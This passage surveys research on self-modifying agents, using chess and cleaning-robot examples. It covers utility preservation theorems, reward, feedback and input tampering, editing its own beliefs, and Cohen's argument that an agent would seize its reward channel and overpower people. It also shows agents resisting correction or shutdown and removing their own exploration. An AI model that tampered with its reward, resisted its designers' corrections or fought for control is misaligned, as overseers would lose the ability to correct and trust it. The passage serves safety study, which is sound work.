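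Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two policies differ only in which modification they make after some history, the agent predicts the same future for both, because it predicts as though its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore gives both policies the same value and may or may not modify itself. A robot that follows this rule has no incentive either to damage its own computer or to avoid damaging it. Everitt and colleagues expect an agent to be ignorant in this sense if its designers assumed that its actions could never affect the agent itself.

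Theorem 16 is the reassuring result. Suppose an agent starts with a policy π₁ that is optimal under the realistic rule, and let πₜ be the policy it has at step *t*. At every history *h* that the agent actually reaches,

Q(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q(*h*, π₁(*h*))

where Q is the realistic value under the original utility function. So whatever the agent has turned itself into, its next action is worth exactly as much as the one its original policy would have picked.

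The proof is by induction. Suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would play badly if its opponent moved the queen. The agent could make the same move now but choose π₁ as its successor instead. This would be at least as good whatever the opponent did, and strictly better if the queen moved. Since the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, choosing π₁ is also strictly better on average. An agent that acts optimally therefore chooses a next policy that also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

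Everitt and colleagues' theorem is more useful for safety than Hibbard's result because it covers every optimal policy, however the policy breaks ties. The agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that don't change its expected utility, such as switching to cleaning the hall before the kitchen when the order doesn't matter. Hibbard's proposition shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this holds even for ignorant agents, which are free to damage themselves.

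### A chess agent that can rewrite its goal

Everitt and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves as text and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function returns the latest reward. A bug in the interface also lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

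Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent expects a utility of 0.6 per step if it plays well. If it replaces its utility function, it will no longer care which moves it makes, and its play will earn only 0.1 per step by the original function. Playing well forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The three agents compare the options as follows:

| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Switches to "always 1" |
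|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step after the switch, and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent gives both options a value of 6 because it assumes that it will go on playing well either way. The realistic agent still makes a good move at the current step, worth 0.6, but knows that it will earn only 0.1 per step from then on. For this agent, the switch is worth

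0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5

The true value of the switch under the original utility function is 1.5 for all three agents. Only the realistic agent calculates this value correctly, so only it is sure to keep playing chess.

It is less clear what a hedonistic agent would do after the switch. In the worst case, it would care only about staying in operation to keep receiving perfect scores, much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. Everitt and colleagues say the agent might also be indifferent to being switched off. They do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

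The realistic agent protects its utility function but not the information that goes into it. Suppose a second bug lets the agent make the chess program send a reward of 1 at every step. The agent's current utility function is the latest reward, so it values exploiting this bug at 10 and honest play at 6, and would exploit the bug. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out. Omohundro makes the same distinction with a robot that stores its number of wins in a register. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing, so protecting a utility function from rewriting doesn't help much if it is the wrong function.

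### What the guarantee depends on

Theorem 16 assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its past modifications. In the chess example, the opponent's moves may depend on the agent's moves, but not on the agent's code. The exceptions Omohundro allows break this assumption. A utility function that rewards changes to itself depends directly on modifications, and an agent that modifies itself to show it is willing to retaliate succeeds only if other agents can see the modification and respond to it.

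If the assumption fails, a realistic agent may have good reason to change its goals. Suppose a rival machine keeps interrupting the chess agent's games, which lowers its expected utility to 0.3 per step, or 3 in total. The rival can read the agent's utility function and would stop if that function placed a high value on revenge. The agent expects that it would then go back to getting 0.6 per step and never need to take revenge. By its present utility function, the change is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7, so the agent adopts a goal that its designers never gave it.

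Everitt and colleagues prefer not to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, because some modifications are useful, such as making a program faster without changing what it does. It may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only such changes. Theorem 16 shows that an ideal agent doesn't need the penalty.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A real robot might install a memory card labelled "map update" without knowing that the card also replaces its utility function. It would value the card only for the map and mispredict its own future behaviour, as the ignorant agent does. Everitt and colleagues say agents should ideally learn such consequences for themselves, but leave this to future work. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* develops a related idea, in which AI systems learn models of their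 own calculations of future value.

Finally, the guarantee covers only histories that the agent reaches through its own choices. After opening with a knight, the chess agent could adopt a policy that plays terribly in every game that began with a pawn move. This would normally be harmless, because those positions can no longer occur. But if the agent later had to start a new game from a position that someone else had set up, the theorem would not guarantee that it would play well. The theorem also leaves out changes that the environment makes to the agent, which Orseau and Ring include in their model of embedded agents.

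### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Some philosophers doubt that rationality gives an agent a reason to preserve its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends. While the agent has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and once it drops the goal, the failure no longer concerns any goal it has. They do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it.

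Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a "wide-scope" view on which someone who isn't taking the necessary means to an end can become consistent in several ways, including by giving up the end. Critics object that these ways don't all seem equally rational.

In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic considered the paper's example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is declining a step she knows is necessary to get one. The paper's answer is that the goal can fail only after Marian has lost it. The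 critic replied that declining the necessary step makes her irrational, whether or not she ever fails at a goal she still holds.

The critic's argument is convincing if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, but less convincing if she only wants to succeed at whatever goal she has at the time. Another commenter described this difference by what an agent maximises. An agent can add up the value of all future states by its present standard, as the realistic agent does, or score each state by the standard it will have at that time. The commenter noted that the second kind of agent would want to give itself very easy goals, as the hedonistic agent does. Replying to a separate comment that likened the paper to Theorem 14, Southan said that the paper's argument is not about hedonistic agents.

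Theorem 16 can't settle this dispute because realistic agents are defined as using their present utility function to judge the future. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such agents perform well by that function. The theorem shows what follows from judging the future in this way, but not that every rational agent does so. *Instrumental succession* raises a similar objection to Omohundro's claim that an AI will plan for its own survival. It argues that the reasoning presupposes either an existing disposition to self-preservation or a fixed final goal and an explicit utility function. Southan found it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that preserve themselves, partly because humans do. But that is a prediction about the systems people are likely to build rather than about all possible rational agents.

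### The cost of a stable goal

An agent that protects its goal will do so even if its designers chose the wrong one. Suppose the chess agent's designers realise that they wanted it to teach beginners rather than beat them. If they install a new utility function, the agent will win fewer games and earn only 0.2 per step under the old function. The agent values being corrected at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.4 and staying uncorrected at 6, so it would give up as much as 3.6 in utility to prevent the correction.

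Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows its operators to correct it. Everitt and colleagues formally model only changes that the agent makes to itself, but they conclude that a realistic agent will also resist changes by its designers. The property that stops the agent from choosing "always 1" also gives it a reason to hinder repairs.

The agent may also turn off its own learning. Some designers want an agent to start with a rough utility function and improve it as it learns what people want. If learning replaces the function, a realistic agent will judge each future replacement by its current function, and may modify itself to stop learning. Designers may be able to avoid this by writing the learning into a single utility function from the start. For example, a cleaning robot could have the fixed goal of doing what its owner prefers and use its history as evidence of those preferences.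 New evidence would then change how the robot cleans without changing its goal.

Exploration is at risk for a similar reason. Designers often make agents try random actions from time to time, because an optimal agent may explore too little to correct its initial beliefs. Suppose these random moves lower the chess agent's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.57 per step. Keeping the routine is then worth 5.7 and removing it is worth 6, so a realistic agent may remove it. The agent makes this decision using the same beliefs that the routine is meant to correct.

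The agent would keep any experiment that it expected to be worthwhile. Schmidhuber notes that a Gödel machine may even rewrite itself to carry out experiments, if it can prove that they have a positive expected net benefit. A realistic agent discards exploration that looks wasteful given its current beliefs.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 applies to agents that always find the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an agent that almost always finds the best action is not guaranteed to be almost as safe.

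They study an agent whose choices may fall short of the best possible value by a small amount ε. If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step *t* onwards can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most that any agent could lose. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on the loss grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step on |
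|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.03 |
| 31 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 1.94 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

The cause is discounting. At the start, the agent might choose a successor that plays well for 66 steps and then scores nothing forever. A loss of 10 that begins 66 steps later is discounted to about 0.0096 at the start, which is within the agent's margin of error. An agent with the same margin of error that can't modify itself decides again at every step, so its loss stays within 0.01. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is close to exact, because in some environments the loss comes within a factor of γ of it.

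The limit applies to the loss averaged over everything the agent might observe, so an agent can fail much sooner in an unlikely situation. Suppose it chooses a successor that will score nothing from the next step on if a particular one-in-a-thousand observation appears. The expected loss is at most 0.001 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.009, which is again within the margin.

Whether this deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care that little about later steps, they lose no more than 0.01 by their own standards. But if they use discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, they would care a great deal about an agent that stopped working at step 67. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With lighter discounting, at a factor of 0.99, the limit does not reach its maximum until step 918.

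Tětek and colleagues find that other imperfections are less dangerous in this respect. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience loses some value, but the possible loss doesn't grow over time. The agent still chooses successors that are optimal given its own utility function, beliefs and patience, so it has no reason to add to its errors. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can reduce value by up to 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs can reduce it by up to about 1.65. Setting ε to zero gives back Theorem 16.

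These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this quickly. Their model also leaves out human operators who could notice the decline and correct it. Still, even an agent that knows it makes mistakes can't necessarily protect itself, because its reasoning about those mistakes is subject to the same margin of error.

### Judging changes on limited evidence

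Practical self-modifying systems have to judge a change from a limited number of trials. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models agents built around a language model with fixed parameters. The agent can edit everything around the model, including its prompts, tools and code, so its behaviour can still change a great deal. Some of its tasks are to write such edits in response to its earlier failures. The paper evaluates every version on the same distribution of user tasks, so an agent can't improve its score by changing which tasks count. This resembles the realistic agent's use of a fixed utility function, but the paper's guarantees about reward carry over to the utility that people actually want only under an extra condition.

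A change can also improve an agent's score now but make the agent worse at learning later. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study systems that modify themselves whenever they can prove that the change will immediately increase their utility, as measured on the evidence they have. In one of their examples, a system uses a polynomial to sort numbers into two classes, and can raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility.

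Suppose a cleaning robot uses such a system to classify patches of floor as clean or dirty by their brightness, and it has ten labelled examples. A polynomial of degree nine can fit any labels for ten different levels of brightness, even labels assigned by coin toss. A perfect score on the examples is therefore no evidence that the robot will classify the next patch correctly. Each increase in the degree may still have looked like an improvement when the robot made it.

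Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps its general guarantee that it can learn from enough examples if and only if the capacity of all the models it could turn itself into has a fixed limit. Capacity measures how many examples a family of models can fit under every possible labelling. They propose accepting a change only if it improves performance on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. Their proofs assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for a robot whose actions affect what it sees next.

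This result does not contradict Theorem 16, because a realistic agent considers the whole future and would weigh the loss of its ability to learn against the immediate gain, whereas the systems that Wang and colleagues study consider only the immediate gain. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies their result to human oversight. Training from human feedback works only if the system generalises from a limited number of corrections to new situations. A system that has increased its capacity without limit may fit every correction and still behave no better in the next situation, even if it never resists being corrected.

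## Changing its own world model

A cleaning robot that keeps its utility function may still change its beliefs about the floor. Those beliefs are data in its memory, and a capable robot needs them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent that performs near-optimally under uncertainty must have a world model and a memory that works like a belief. Whether the robot gains by altering its beliefs depends on whether its score is based on the floor itself or on its beliefs about the floor.

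### Why honest evidence cannot be expected to raise a belief

An agent that follows Bayes' rule gives each possible model of the world a weight. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the model gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this rule for an agent that acts as well as observes. For a single step it is

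w(ν | *hao*) = w(ν | *h*) × ν(*o* | *ha*) / ξ(*o* | *ha*)

Here w(ν | *h*) is the weight of model ν after history *h*, and ν(*o* | *ha*) is the probability that ν assigns to observation *o* after action *a*. The last term, ξ(*o* | *ha*), is the average of that probability over all the models, weighted by w(ν | *h*).

Before acting, the agent doesn't know which observation will follow. It can work out the weight it expects to give ν afterwards by averaging over the possibilities:

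Σₒ ξ(*o* | *ha*) × w(ν | *hao*) = w(ν | *h*) × Σₒ ν(*o* | *ha*) = w(ν | *h*)

The ξ terms cancel, and a model's probabilities for all possible observations add up to 1, so the expected weight after the observation equals the weight before it.

Suppose the robot has just cleaned a room and believes with probability 0.7 that it is clean. Its camera shows a clean floor 90% of the time if the room is clean and 20% of the time if it is dirty. The robot expects a clean image with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and that image would raise its belief to about 0.91. A dirty image has probability 0.31 and would lower its belief to about 0.23. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each image, is 0.7, the robot's current belief. The robot can choose where to look and when to stop, but before each look, the belief it expects to have afterward equals the belief it has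 now.

The equation takes the action as given. Cleaning a room makes it more likely to be clean, but the robot already includes this in its prediction before it looks. The equation also applies only to the belief itself, not necessarily to quantities computed from it. If the robot earned a point whenever its belief was above 0.9, looking would earn the point with probability 0.69 and not looking would earn nothing, so the robot would have a legitimate reason to look.

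The robot can expect a more favourable belief only if it interferes with the process, by editing its memory, replacing its update rule or filtering its evidence. A filter works only if the update rule doesn't account for it. Suppose the robot sets its camera software to replace every dirty image with a clean one. If the robot takes this into account, a clean image carries no information and its belief stays at 0.7. If its update rule still treats the images as unfiltered and independent, its belief rises to 0.91 after one image, 0.98 after two and above 0.99 after three. A robot that updates correctly and remembers its own actions would also have to erase its memory of installing the filter.

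According to Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, an agent has to choose between world models by checking which one best explains its history. It can evaluate a new utility function by predicting what would happen if it adopted that function, but it can't evaluate a new world model this way because the prediction would come from the model it already has. Checking models against the history works only if the history is intact.

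### An agent that can edit its belief

Suppose the robot can spend the next hour either cleaning the room or rewriting the part of its memory that holds its belief about the room. Cleaning leaves the room clean with probability 0.7. Rewriting the belief makes the robot certain that the room is clean, but the room will be clean with probability only 0.2, because somebody else might clean it.

| How the robot scores its options | Cleaning | Editing the belief | Choice |
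|---|---|---|---|
| By how strongly it will believe that the room is clean | 0.7 | 1.0 | Edits |
| By how likely the room is to be clean, according to its present model | 0.7 | 0.2 | Cleans |

The robot in the top row doesn't know exactly what it will believe after cleaning and looking, but the equation above shows that it should expect 0.7 on average. If neither robot could edit its beliefs, both would value cleaning at 0.7 and doing nothing at 0.2, so they would behave identically and engineers could not tell from tests which design they had built.

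The robot in the bottom row also has a reason to keep its beliefs accurate. Suppose it could clean the room and then, without any effort, make itself certain that the room was clean. The room would be just as clean that evening, but the robot would see no need to check it. If it checked reliably and cleaned again when necessary, with the same 0.7 chance of success, the probability of a clean room would rise to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. By the robot's present model, false certainty would therefore lower the probability of a clean room by 0.21.

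### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box is to score the agent's world model instead of its observations. The agent first has to learn that model from its actions and observations.

To choose a model, the agent looks for the program *q* with the highest value of

P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|)

where P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce the history, and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its weight doubles and it wins. With enough further evidence, the better fit of the longer program would outweigh the extra bit.

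The designers have to write the utility function before this model exists, so they can't refer to its parts by name. They write a specification instead, such as a description of a particular person and of what it means for that person to be healthy. During a training period, a temporary utility function motivates the agent to explore. Once it has a good enough model, the agent finds the part of the model that matches the specification and switches to its permanent utility function:

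*u*(*h*) = Σ_*z* P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_*q*(*h*, *z*)

Here *z* is one possible history of the model's hidden states. If the robot's utility is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, and its model gives a clean room a probability of 0.7, then *u*(*h*) is 0.7.

Hibbard tests the idea on a small environment with three on-off variables. Two of them each copy another variable's previous value, and the third follows a rule that fails 1% of the time. The agent can see two of the variables and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the hidden one. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that replaces what it sees with values of its choice. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the correct model, and then proves that with this model it will not use the switch. The agent must be nearly sure of the hidden value to guess well, and if it blinded itself, it would miss the rule's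 occasional failures and guess worse.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent can see the variable it has to predict. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right on the other, so it scores 0.875 on average. An agent scores 0.5 if it keeps its delusion box on.

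Hibbard acknowledges that these two examples are not a proof for agents in general. The specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. The agent may learn the wrong model because of a coincidence in its data, and no known algorithm is sure to find the best program. An agent that has perfectly learned a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it, so it loses its motive to leave its observations alone. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in an environment the designers know nothing about, but thinks they usually know enough about the physical world. In an unknown environment they would struggle to define any utility function, since even an accurate reward depends on knowing what the agent should be doing.

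The examples also leave out belief tampering. Their agent can distort its observations, but it can't edit its history or its model. The probability P(*z* | *h*, *q*) in the formula is a belief, and a physical robot might be able to raise it to 1 by rewriting the history in its memory. The robot will do this if it plans by predicting what the formula will return in future, but not if it uses its present model to predict the state of the room. The two calculations agree when the evidence hasn't been tampered with, so designers could easily implement the unsafe one by mistake.

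### What the utility function is about

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, separates four things that an agent could value: states of the environment, observations, internal states and actions. In this model the environment produces observations, which change the agent's internal state. The agent uses its internal state to choose an action, and the action changes the environment. A belief is an internal state, so the incentive to edit one depends on which of the four the utility function covers. For the cleaning robot, the possibilities are:

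| Utility is defined over | Example of a goal | What achieves the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The floor is clean | Cleaning |
| Observations | The camera image shows a clean floor | Cleaning, or faking the image |
| Internal states | The robot believes that the floor is clean | Cleaning, faking a convincing image, or editing the belief |
| Actions | The robot runs its brush | Running the brush, whatever happens to the floor |

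The post uses this scheme to argue that wireheading is a confused concept. An agent that values observations might build itself a virtual reality but would typically leave its internal states alone, whereas one that values internal states might change its observations or its internal states. Each is pursuing what it values. The post finds no reasonable answer to whether an agent that values only its actions is wireheading.

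Observers usually cannot tell these agents apart by their behaviour. A robot that doesn't know it can fool its camera will clean the floor whether it values a clean floor or the camera's image of one. Even refusing to use a delusion box would not show which kind of agent it is. In the post's example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. She may care about the real world, or she may care only about her observations and intensely dislike the sight of herself entering the simulation. The first explanation is simpler, but both fit her behaviour.

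Training has the same weakness. If designers reward an agent for taking actions that people approve of, it could learn to value either those actions or circumstances in which people approve of whatever it does. Either value would earn the same reward, so the training method's biases determine which one the agent learns.

The scheme also relies on a boundary between agent and environment that, as the post acknowledges, does not exist in reality. Suppose the robot's goal is that the house should contain no record of a dirty floor. This is a goal about the environment, but the robot's memory is in the house, so erasing that memory would help achieve it. To give the robot no reason to edit its beliefs, a goal must concern some other part of the world, such as the floor, and not the beliefs themselves.

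### Two explanations for the same rewards

Designers often send a reward when they are satisfied and leave the agent to work out what the reward is for, rather than specifying what they want in advance. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, people want an AI to put an apricot on a plate, and they press a button when it succeeds. The AI learns from the button's signal, even though the people want the apricot.

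Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent may wrongly conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers. They argue that no observation can refute this conclusion. Two of them explain the argument with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

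In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models the agent might form. In the "distal" model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward equally well, so by Bayes' rule the rewards don't change the models' relative weights. An agent that starts out 99% confident in the distal model will be just as confident after a million such rewards.

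The agent can test which model is right by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes through the camera. From then on it tries to control what the camera sees. Its designers can't correct it by sending a low reward afterwards, since that is also just a number entering through the same channel.

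The argument that an advanced agent would do this, and that it would be dangerous, rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
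5. It is possible for the agent to gain secure control of its reward.
6. It would beat people who tried to stop it.

The first four lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal model. The other two make the result catastrophic. More energy could always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, accidents or people, so the agent would compete with humanity for all of it.

A simple calculation shows how the assumptions about bias and cost work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is right, and the test costs 0.6 in lost reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, the test is worthwhile when

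0.01 × 0.4 × (steps remaining) > 0.6

which means more than 150 steps. If the proximal model takes 30 more bits to describe than the distal one, and the agent halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the probability falls to about one in a billion. The agent would then need about 1.6 billion remaining steps to justify the test.

### Objections to the two-models argument

Cohen's own exception is a chess-playing agent. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a far simpler model than one with a planet, a computer and a program that judges whether the agent has won. The agent would also find it hard to run an experiment because it can only move pieces. This exception is unlikely to apply to a household robot, which needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model would take little extra description.

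One of the podcast's hosts suggested training the agent to reject the proximal model. Designers could sometimes cover the box themselves and tell the agent that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as a button. He said the new data would then fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. He left open whether designers could add enough such complications to make the agent ignore the proximal model.

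Another suggestion was that the agent might change its own code or memory, which would be much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that a maximum value in a memory cell would not last if people switched the agent off the next day. The agent would still have to protect itself, so the easier tampering would not remove the danger.

Cohen also admits that an advanced agent need not satisfy the second assumption, because he and Hutter have designed one that doesn't. Their pessimistic agent plans for the worst case among the models it finds plausible, which discourages it from trying anything new. But Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do satisfy the assumption unless designers deliberately prevent this.

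A more basic objection is that an agent could believe the proximal model without wanting to act on it. Turner's argument that trained agents need not optimise reward covered only agents that don't plan with a world model. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* makes a similar case about agents that do. It describes a learner with a world model and a separate record of how desirable each part of that model is. When a reward differs from the learner's expectation, a simple procedure adjusts the desirability of whatever the learner was thinking about. The learner then plans to get what it finds desirable, which may not be the reward signal.

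The post gives the example of a child who learns to want candy because eating it is rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same rewards. Because candy already predicts those rewards, they cause no surprise, and so no adjustment that would make the child want the brain signals. Timing may also matter, because credit may go mainly to things that come slightly before a reward rather than to the reward signal itself. According to the post, such an agent might therefore want more reward as one desire among many, but would probably not care about reward alone.

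Cohen responds to such doubts by arguing that some tasks force an agent to reason about reward. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out quickly what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to understand where its reward comes from, but it doesn't show that the agent will value reward above everything else outside the games. An agent without that desire might still be unsafe. The post warns that it would by default try to sabotage the procedure that adjusts its desires, to keep the ones it has.

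Hibbard's agents avoid the problem differently. In his second example, the agent switches its delusion box on and off and finds that the variable it was watching has kept its value in the meantime. Like Cohen's agent with the piece of paper, it learns that the image and the world can differ. But it continues to pursue the variable in the world, because its designers specified that variable in advance instead of relying on a reward signal to identify it. The designers therefore have to describe what they want well enough for the agent to find it in a model that nobody has seen yet.

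### When the agent's memory is false

An agent may also have false beliefs because something else has altered its memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study ideal agents whose environment can rewrite their record of past actions and observations. Such an agent can sometimes detect a forgery, because a record is false if it contains an action that the agent's policy would not have chosen.

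This check is easy to defeat. The environment can let the agent run for a while, delete the second half of the new entries and change the last remaining observation. All the recorded actions are still ones the agent would have taken, so it doesn't detect the change and continues from there. Orseau and Ring prove that the environment can repeat this so that the number of undetected changes grows in proportion to time.

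A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but the environment could still replace the whole record with a false one of the right length. It would have to predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can do this without limit to reward-maximising and prediction-seeking agents, which settle into predictable behaviour in some environments. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to predict, and they argue that the environment could fool it only a finite number of times, though they admit a gap in the argument. An agent that wanted to deceive its future self would have an advantage over any outside forger, because it could use its own policy to work out which actions to record.

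Unreliable memory can also make it useful to act at random. In one of Orseau and Ring's environments, the agent receives a reward only if it does something different from what it did at the second step. Until then, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never receives a reward. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability receives a reward half the time.

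### When the model's categories change

Honest learning can also disrupt a goal by changing the terms in which the agent describes the world, a problem researchers call an ontological crisis. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of Alice, whose utility function scores three-dimensional worlds. If she discovers that the world has four dimensions, her utility function no longer applies to anything in her model. She might extend it by adding up the utilities of all the three-dimensional worlds inside the four-dimensional one, which could give her infinite utility. Or she might treat her old function as valid only for a three-dimensional world and reconsider what she should value.

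The post is fairly optimistic that AI systems could keep functioning through such a crisis, because people kept acting after learning they were made of atoms. Hibbard's agents can face a milder version as they continue to learn, since a specification that matched one part of the old model may match a different part of the new one, or nothing at all.

A cleaning robot might begin with a flat map of the floor and the goal of having no dirty squares. Later it learns a better model, in which rugs have undersides and dust hangs in the air. It must then decide whether dust under a rug counts as dirt. If it judges each option by the score it will receive afterwards, it has a reason to choose the definition that is easiest to satisfy. A robot that judges the future by its current utility function has no such reason, but that function does not define whether dust under a rug counts as dirt. The theorem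 by Everitt and colleagues is about preserving a utility function the agent already has, so it does not cover this choice.

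## Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Isolating or encrypting the reward process may not stop a capable agent for long, as Omohundro argued about locked code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore looks for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

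Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that Majha and colleagues drew. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the quantities it is trying to maximise, and circles represent everything else that matters. Solid arrows show causes and effects, as before, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

An agent has a reason to influence something only if it can affect that thing and the effect would raise its utility. In the diagram, the thing must therefore lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a utility. A cleaning robot that maximises the reward it receives has at least two such paths:

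action → state of the floor → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designers want the robot to increase its utility only through its effects on the floor. To remove the reason to tamper, they have to change what the robot maximises so that altering the reward function can't affect its utility.

This test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. For example, if the robot's reward function already gave every floor the maximum score, the diagram would still include the path through the function, but the robot would gain nothing by editing the function.

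Some paths run through the agent's own later decisions. If the robot's utility depends only on the floor, the camera image can affect that utility only by helping the robot choose what to do next. The robot's only reason to influence the image is then to make it more informative, for example by wiping the lens.

Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to study several kinds of interference. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In feedback tampering, the agent interferes with the information people use to train or update the reward function, for instance by replacing the manufacturer's update with its own. The researchers treat this as a form of reward-function tampering because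 the agent ends up with the wrong function either way. In input tampering, the reward function stays the same but receives false information. For example, a self-driving car might discover a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

### Planning with the current reward function

Their running example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

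θ_D × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_R × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_D should be 1 and θ_R should be −1, but the agent starts with these values swapped by mistake. The user stands on the direct route to the goal area and corrects both values when the agent passes. The agent can also change the values itself using two squares in the grid, each of which switches one value between 1 and −1.

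Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Gathering the rocks under the mistaken values earns 2 per step, and gathering the diamond under the corrected values earns 1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both values to 1 and gathers all three objects, which earns 3 per step.

The remedy comes from Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. At step *k*, the agent predicts the states that would follow from each plan and scores all of them with the reward function it has at step *k*. If *S*ₜ is the state at step *t* and Θₜ is the reward function at that step, the agent stops maximising

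R(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and maximises this instead:

R(*S*ₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(*S*ₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Later reward functions no longer appear in the sum, so setting both values to 1 doesn't improve a plan's score. But if the function changes, the agent will pursue a different objective from then on and may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, or TI, and distinguish agents by whether they plan for it.

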